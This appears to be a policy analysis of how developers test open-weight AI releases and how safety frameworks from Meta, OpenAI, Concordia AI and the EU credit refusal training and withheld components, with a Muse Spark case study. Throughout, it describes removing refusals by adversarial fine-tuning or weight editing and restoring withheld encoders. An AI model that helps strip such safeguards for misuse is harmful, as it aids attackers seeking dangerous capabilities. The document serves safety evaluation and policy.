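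Thinking Machines then fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and cybersecurity tests on them. The variants remained comparable to other open models. The company took this as evidence that removing Inkling's refusals would not create a new danger.

This test was shallower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the variants to comply, but not to improve at biology or cybersecurity, so the results show the capabilities Inkling already had, not those a well-funded attacker could add through further training. The company also gave no scores, so readers can't calculate any of the three differences in the worked example and have to trust its judgement that they were acceptable. However, it used more outside testers than OpenAI did, and its argument is plausible for a model that it doesn't consider the most capable available.

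### Testing a release with a missing part

When a developer withholds a component, the tester has to supply the missing part, because its absence is the adversary's obstacle, rather than refusals. In the invented speech model from earlier, listeners recognised the copied speaker 10% of the time without the voice encoder, which is no better than guessing, and 92% of the time with it. Suppose the best public substitute raises recognition to 70%. Withholding the encoder then removes only 22 of the 82 points above guessing, or about 27% of the capability.

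If no public part fits, the tester should train one on the budget assumed for the attacker. This test would have been informative for Chameleon, whose image output the Anole project restored in about four chip-hours. The tester should also look for other ways to get the capability, such as the prefixing that let Kyutai's smaller speech model imitate a voice without a voice embedding model.

Unlike outsiders, the developer has the original part and can measure the capability with it attached. That score is a reasonable estimate of what substitutes will eventually achieve. If another open model already copies voices at 85%, the speech model with its 70% substitute adds nothing today, but it could outperform that model by 7 points once somebody builds an encoder as good as the original.

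### How the results can mislead

A worst-case test finds the worst result the tester managed to produce, which may be much less severe than the worst possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and had gaps, such as a lack of examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools and didn't try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which might have helped more than the training they used.

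Test results also depend on how the model is modified. In the Llama 3 tests, fine-tuning away the safeguards usually lowered scores for answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, whereas editing the weights directly barely affected them. A tester who damages the model while modifying it may mistake the damage for a lack of capability. Casper and colleagues add that training data strongly affects how well adversarial fine-tuning works. It is therefore worth trying several methods and datasets, and reporting whether scores were still rising when training stopped.

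A tester may also have less skill or money than a real attacker. OpenAI could use the training system that produced its best reasoning models, which a small company or an outside auditor can't do. Even OpenAI's budget is modest compared with a government's. A result is easier to interpret if the tester states what kind of attacker they assumed and how much they spent, because "below the threshold after a million dollars of training" is a much stronger claim than "below the threshold".

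Better methods will also appear after the release, when the developer can no longer restrict the model. The remaining margin must therefore cover future improvements in training methods and tools as well as errors in today's test. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and argue that the margin of safety must be set differently for them.

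The comparison with existing models has a different weakness, because those models keep improving. During the gpt-oss study, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to its comparison. Both were competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology, which strengthened the case for release even though gpt-oss had not become safer. In cybersecurity, The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, level with a closed model from that February on a set of 70 tasks. If a release would add risk today, the developer may only have to wait a few months until, by this comparison, it no longer does.

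A series of releases that each add a little risk can still lead to a dangerous model. Suppose the best open model scores 58% and each new release scores 4 points more than the last. The third release would score 70% and reach the danger threshold, even though every developer could truthfully report a small added risk. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. A small added risk should therefore not justify releasing a model that is close to the threshold.

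### Matching the depth of testing to the model

A full worst-case study is too expensive to require of every release. If a model with 1 billion parameters does poorly on biology even without refusals, its developer should not need to spend a million dollars on further training to show that it is safe. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue for proportional evaluation because developers designed most existing tests for closed models, and these tests miss the particular risks of open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

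Proportionality means weighing what a test would reveal against the burden it imposes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that this requires evidence about both, and asks researchers to document how effective and how burdensome their tests are compared with the alternatives. A regulator has little reason to demand a test if a less burdensome one is equally effective.

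A developer could reasonably test every substantial release with its refusals removed, since this is cheap and reveals most of what the safeguards hide. If the result came near the danger threshold or exceeded that of the best public model, the developer would train the model further in a dangerous subject and test it again. Both conditions hold in the worked example, so the developer should run this second, more expensive test.

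The main objection is that a developer has to know roughly how dangerous a model is before deciding how hard to test it. A weak first test could make a dangerous model seem not to need a second, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to make the first test weak. General ability could serve as a second trigger for the full study. Scores on ordinary science and programming tests are harder to understate, because the developer usually wants to advertise them. The Llama 3 results also suggest that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability. A model that leads other open models on those tests should get the full study even if its first hazardous-task score is low.

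## How much credit a safety framework should give refusals and missing parts

After testing a modified model, a developer still has to decide whether to publish it. Several large developers follow a safety framework, a published set of rules that links a model's level of danger to what the company will do with it. The decision usually takes three steps:

1. The developer rates the risk of the model without its safeguards.
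2. It judges how far each mitigation, such as refusal training or monitoring, reduces that risk.
3. It compares the remaining risk with the level it accepts for release.

In outline:

remaining risk = risk before mitigation − credit for mitigations

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so frameworks use broad levels such as "moderate" and "high". For a model that starts at "high", the credit given to mitigations can decide whether the weights are released. Suppose two companies test the same model and both rate it high. The first decides that refusals bring the risk down to moderate and publishes the weights. The second gives no credit for anything a user can undo, so it keeps the weights private.

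### What the frameworks count

In its first framework, Meta (2025) put a model in the high category if it gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack. Meta labelled that category "Do not release", but also planned to apply mitigations that would reduce the risk to moderate, at which level a model could be released. The table of thresholds doesn't specify which mitigations would be enough.

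Meta replaced this text in April 2026. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classes a model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack, and the heading for that category is now "Deploy with mitigations". The new heading sounds much more permissive, but the old rules already allowed mitigations to move a model down a level.

The 2026 text is more explicit that refusals count as a mitigation for chemical and biological risk. It gives an example of a passing score on BioTIER, a set of prompts about biological weapons. In that example, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under each of a set of typical attacks.

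For open weights, Meta says it will also consider adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Read literally, this means a refusal that retraining removes earns no credit. Dombrowski and colleagues found that models without safeguards answered up to 95% of dangerous requests, so their refusal rate was as low as about 5%, far below 40%. But Meta doesn't specify whether an open-weight model has to pass the BioTIER example before or after retraining. The test is fairly easy to pass before retraining but nearly impossible to pass afterwards with current methods.

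OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists refusals that withstand jailbreaks among its possible safeguards against malicious users. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, however, it rated a version that almost never refused. That version stayed below the "High" threshold, so OpenAI didn't need to give refusals any credit. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the score had been higher.

In November 2026, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published an open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. It starts from what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, and refusals can do little to lower a rating made on that basis. Tse and colleagues also describe modules that a developer could train separately and withhold.

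The 2025 safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models lists training a model to refuse and initially not offering its weights for download as examples of mitigations. It also asks that mitigations withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. The code matters for open models because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

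| Framework | Refusal training | Withheld components | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Not named in the thresholds | Not named in the thresholds | The planned release affects which tests Meta runs |
| Meta, 2026 | Named | Not named | Assumes adversaries can retrain the model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Named | Not named | OpenAI rated gpt-oss without its refusals |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026 | Carries little weight | Names withheld modules as a newer method | Considers what a well-resourced actor could extract |
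| EU code, 2025 | Named | Not named, though all the weights may be held back at first | Mitigations should withstand fine-tuning attacks |

These texts barely mention withheld components, perhaps because they treat a model as a single file that a company either publishes or keeps. Meta came closest in 2026, when it promised a new safety report if a released model gains a new type of input or output that makes it more capable in a dangerous field. That promise would apply if Meta later published a missing image decoder, but not if an outsider built one.

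### Muse Spark before its weights were public

Meta's decisions about its Muse Spark models in 2026 show how much depends on the credit a safety framework gives refusals and missing parts. Meta released the first model as a closed product on 8 April, although Mark Zuckerberg promised that the family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta announced its new framework the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

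Meta dropped the heading "Do not release" from a risk category just as it launched a model that it would put in that category. The timing looks convenient, but the new framework also made it easier for a model to count as high risk, since the old test for the most serious category was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model high risk for chemistry and biology before safeguards. Part of the evidence came from 44 tasks that experts designed around the steps most likely to stop an attacker. Meta gave the tasks to a "helpful-only" version of the model, without alignment training, and to three unnamed open-weight models. Meta counted an answer as possibly enabling an attack if the answer averaged at least half the available points.

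| Type of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight model | Second open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

The strongest open-weight model did about as well as Muse Spark. There were so few tasks that a difference of one or two between the models means little. The open-weight model also graded all the answers, including its own, which could have raised its score. Meta gave the models no tools, so a real attacker with internet access might do better with any of them.

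The company then credited a set of safeguards with reducing the risk to "moderate or lower". These included refusals, ways to deter people who repeatedly try to misuse the service, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta AI, the service that runs Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of harmful BioTIER prompts and at least 92% under each of five fixed attacks. The open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 refused 21.2% and 13.3%.

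This lower rating applied only to the hosted service. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because users had no access to the weights. The deterrence and monitoring also depend on Meta running the model. If Meta had published the weights that month, the downloaded model would have kept only one of these safeguards, its refusals, and nobody had tested whether the refusals would survive retraining.

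In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, called Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. The reason was possible misuse in chemistry and biology, according to PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, a machine-written news summary. Wang's opinion matters because the Chief AI Officer is one of two people who can approve a release under Meta's framework.

### How Meta came to publish Muse Spark Open

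Meta widened access in steps while still running the model itself. In June it released a version called Contemplating, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the existing safeguards were still adequate. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes the next version, which Meta offered to outside developers through an API, with the ability to call tools.

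In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, the family's first open-weight model, with 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse Spark. Meta reasoned that Glimmer was generally less capable than Spark and so didn't count as frontier AI under the framework. But it assessed Glimmer anyway and rated its risk moderate or lower, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. One reason it gave was that Glimmer scored below larger open-weight models and so was unlikely to enable new threats.

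The same card includes scores for Kimi K3, one of those larger models. Setting them beside Muse Spark's April scores shows how quickly the comparison had changed.

| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 88.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
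| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 85.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 87.3% | 81.9% | 80.2% |

By August, anyone could download a model with scores similar to those of the original Muse Spark. That model, Kimi K3, did better on three of the six tests and worse on the other three. The tests mostly measure scientific knowledge, and Meta may have run them slightly differently in the two documents, so the scores can't establish that the models would be equally useful to an attacker.

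Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reported that Zuckerberg argued restricting open-source AI would be a mistake. Constantin reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September but would not say whether it would open that model. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and PyTorch confirms that it is version 1.2.

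Meta therefore published a different version from the one Wang had called unsuitable in May. It gave this version, Muse Spark Open, "additional safety post-training" because of the risks of open weights. It also assessed the model under a newer set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and stated that the model met the thresholds for release. Stronger open-weight models had also appeared in the meantime.

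The extra post-training is the only mitigation Meta names in its announcement. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report, but the announcement doesn't include the rating before safeguards, so readers can't tell from it how much credit the post-training received.

Three explanations would fit. Meta might have rated version 1.2 as moderate even without refusals, which would require a different threshold in the new framework or a drop in dangerous capability. A drop seems unlikely in an updated version of a model already rated high. Meta might instead have rated the model high and counted the extra post-training as reducing the risk enough. Or it might have decided that the release added little to what people could already download. The second explanation would be the most worrying, because the release came with support for fine-tuning and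 reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch. Meta expects people to retrain this model, and many could weaken its refusals without meaning to.

Publishing the model's score after removing its refusals and training it further in biology would largely settle how much credit the refusals and missing parts deserve. In its April framework, Meta committed to this kind of training for any model whose weights it might release.

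### Whether Meta left anything out

Axios reported in April that Meta planned to keep some parts of its open models proprietary. This could have meant a withheld component, but the October announcement doesn't mention one. It describes a download with all 816 billion parameters that developers can run and customise.

Meta has mostly withheld whole models and services. It announced no base model for Muse Spark Open, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary. The monitoring that contributed to Muse Spark's lower rating also stays on Meta's servers, which leaves the public version with fewer safeguards. If Axios's sources meant only these omissions, its report was accurate but had little to do with removing a dangerous capability.

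### No credit for refusals

People who would give refusals no credit can argue that refusals are too weak a safeguard for the harm in question. A framework for catastrophic risk is supposed to prevent rare events caused by determined people. Casper and colleagues note that removing even unusually durable safeguards may take minutes and tens of dollars, which would hardly stop someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon.

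The risk hidden by such credit would also grow as models improve. Refusals hid more capability in the larger Llama 3 models than in the smaller ones, and full credit for refusals would have given all of them the same low rating.

A framework can give refusals no credit and still make them a condition of release. This answers the usual objection that developers would stop training models to refuse if it brought them no credit. Developers would have to include refusals but could not use them to justify leaving out other safeguards. Thinking Machines has taken roughly this approach with Inkling, which it trained to refuse without counting refusals as a durable safeguard.

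Once one person removes the refusals, they can upload the modified model for everyone to use. This is consistent with the no-credit view, which already includes the assumption that adversaries will have a version without refusals.

### Partial credit for stopping casual misuse

One argument for giving refusals partial credit is that most people use a model without modifying it. A teenager who asks for instructions on impulse may give up after a refusal. Many people reach open models through companies that host them, and Meta lists seven such platforms for Muse Spark Open. If those companies run the official version, its refusals apply to everyone who uses the model on their platforms.

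This example, with invented numbers, shows how a modified copy changes the number of people refusals stop. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 950 are casual users and 50 can retrain it. Refusals stop 95% of the casual users and none of the skilled ones. Someone then publishes a copy without refusals, and 80% of the casual users find it.

| Situation | People who get help | Harm, if each skilled person counts 100 times as much |
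|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 1,000 | 5,950 |
| Refusals, before a modified copy appears | 98 | 5,048 |
| Refusals, after a modified copy appears | 820 | 5,770 |

Refusals at first reduce the number of people who get help by 90%, but by only 18% once the copy is available. If skilled people cause most of the harm, refusals prevent 15% of it at first and 3% later.

The weighting in the last column may give refusals too little credit, because novices need a model's help more than experts do. Meta's framework includes the spread of weapons to small groups with low or moderate skill as one of its outcomes. But even if novices matter most, the modified copy removes most of the benefit of refusals, since downloading a file takes far less skill than retraining a model.

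How quickly this happens depends partly on the hardware. According to Meta, Muse Spark Open needs two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few casual users own those, so most would also need someone willing to host a modified version. Muse Glimmer can run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Refusals in a very large model may therefore deter casual misuse for longer.

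Even this advantage tends to shrink. Compressed copies such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* need less memory. At 4 bits each, 816 billion parameters take up about 408 gigabytes. Hardware also improves, and users can rent it.

Partial credit is reasonable for common harms, such as harassment or crude scams, where stopping half the attempts prevents about half the damage. It is much harder to justify for a catastrophe that a single group could cause. A framework could assess the two kinds of harm separately, so that refusals lower a model's assessed risk of everyday misuse but never move it below a catastrophic-risk threshold.

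### When an equal model is already public

The third position is that credit hardly matters if people can already download an equally dangerous model. Withholding another one would protect nobody, while publishing it might help researchers and small companies. The objection about modified copies strengthens this argument, since everyone can already use the same modified copy of the older model.

Under several frameworks, a developer's obligations depend partly on what others have already released. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is available for download.

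Changes to Meta's framework show why the choice of baseline matters. In 2025, Meta limited the framework to outcomes that people could not achieve with "existing tools and resources". In 2026, it kept this phrase but added "without access to general-purpose AI". Under the earlier wording, a dangerous open model could itself become an existing tool, and the framework might then no longer cover the harm that model made possible. The later wording prevents this. It affects which outcomes the framework covers, not how each model is rated, and Meta still compares its models with others, as it did for Muse Glimmer.

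In the spring, Meta did not treat matching an existing open-weight model as enough to justify releasing Muse Spark's weights. Its own tests had found an open-weight model that performed about as well, yet Wang called Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Meta was also trying to re-establish itself commercially.

The comparison is fair only if testers give both models the same further training. Two models may also do equally well on biology questions while one is much better at using tools or planning a long project. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the US and built it for such long tasks, so matching scores on knowledge tests would not be enough to show that another model is equally capable.

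Small increases can also add up, as in the series of releases that ends above the danger threshold. If the best public model is already too dangerous, releasing a second one gives attackers another option and makes the first harder to restrict. An equal public model is therefore a good reason to publish only when both models are below the threshold.

### Credit for withheld parts

A withheld component can earn more credit than a refusal because the release lacks part of what the capability needs. But people who oppose credit for refusals can make a similar argument against credit for withheld components. If one laboratory publishes a compatible voice encoder, everyone can use it, including people who could never have trained one.

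The protection therefore tends to disappear suddenly. Suppose the chance that a substitute appears is 5% each month. The chance that none has appeared is:

after 12 months: 0.95¹² = 54%

after 24 months: 0.95²⁴ = 29%

Over the two years, the component provides protection about 56% of the time on average. A developer who gives it full credit on the day of release would overstate its value over that period by nearly 80%, even if the release has no other weakness. The monthly chance is uncertain and rises if the developer publishes the component's design or if many people want the missing capability.

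Meta's 2026 framework has a rule that could cover withheld components, though it doesn't name them. The company plans to test models with existing tools that could improve their capabilities. A public substitute for a missing encoder is such a tool. The tester could attach it, rate the complete system, and give credit for withholding the encoder only to the extent that the substitute couldn't replace it.

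That rule covers the tools available at release. Meta may re-evaluate its mitigations later, but it can't recall downloaded weights if a substitute makes withholding a component ineffective. The developer therefore has to allow for future substitutes before release. A cautious way to do this is to rate the model with the original component attached. If the complete system stays below the threshold, the release is acceptable whether or not a substitute appears, and withholding the component is an extra precaution.

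Partial credit makes more sense for voice copying than for biological weapons. Delaying a convenient tool for telephone fraud by a year could protect many people, even if criminals eventually get one. But if other open models already copy voices equally well, withholding the encoder earns almost no credit.

If a developer withholds a removable module of hazardous knowledge, an outsider generally can't substitute a module from another model, and so has to steal the original or teach the released model the subject. A framework could give withholding the module nearly as much credit as filtering the pretraining data, if the released model relearns the subject as slowly as a model trained on filtered data would. Nobody has yet shown this in a frontier model.

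### Releasing in stages

A developer can also control when people get access. In a staged release, the developer typically starts with a hosted service or a small group of users and publishes the weights later, if at all. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Meta did something similar across versions of Muse Spark, moving from its own products to an API and then to open weights in about six months.

A developer can stage a release without removing a capability or trusting a suppression method. While the model is hosted, the developer can watch how people try to misuse it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Outside testers have time to fine-tune it under supervision. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the companies responsible for the software can use the delay to fix some of the flaws.

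The benefits of a delay depend on what people do with the time. If someone repairs a flaw before the weights are released, no modified copy of the model can exploit it in an updated system. A delay only postpones the risk if nobody learns or fixes anything in the meantime. It may still look like a success, because other companies will probably have released equally capable models by then, and the release will compare more favourably with what is already available.

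Staged release works better for cybersecurity than for biology, where six months is little time to develop vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer stop misuse, and the objection about modified copies applies in full. A framework should therefore base credit on the defences people completed during the earlier stages, not on how many months passed.

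### Evidence for each measure

The table lists what a developer would have to show before crediting each measure with reducing a catastrophic risk, except where a measure gets credit only for reducing everyday misuse.

| Measure | Evidence that would earn credit | What would cancel the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | For everyday misuse only: most people use the official version, and few can find or run another | A modified copy that is easy to find and run |
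| Unlearning or tamper-resistant training | Independent testers find that restoring the capability costs about as much as teaching it to a similar model that never had it, and that this cost is itself high | One cheap attack, or suppressed facts that return after training on other material |
| A guard model published with the weights | For everyday misuse only: surveys show that hosting services keep it switched on | Services that disable it, or users who run the weights themselves |
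| Withheld encoder or decoder | The model stays below the danger threshold with the best substitute that a well-funded tester can find or train | A better substitute, a leak, or another route to the capability |
| Withheld knowledge module | The released model relearns the subject as slowly as one pretrained on filtered data, and that is slow enough to deter the expected attacker | Theft of the module, or a cheaper way to teach the subject |
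| Filtered pretraining data | A version without refusals still scores low after training in the subject and when given relevant documents | Better training data or methods, or easy access to the missing documents |
| Staged release | Records of attempted misuse, and defences that people completed before the weights became public | An early leak, or new uses of the model that those defences don't cover |
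| Equal models already public | Both models score about the same after identical further training, and both stay below the danger threshold | A lead for the new model in longer tasks, or evidence that both models are too dangerous |
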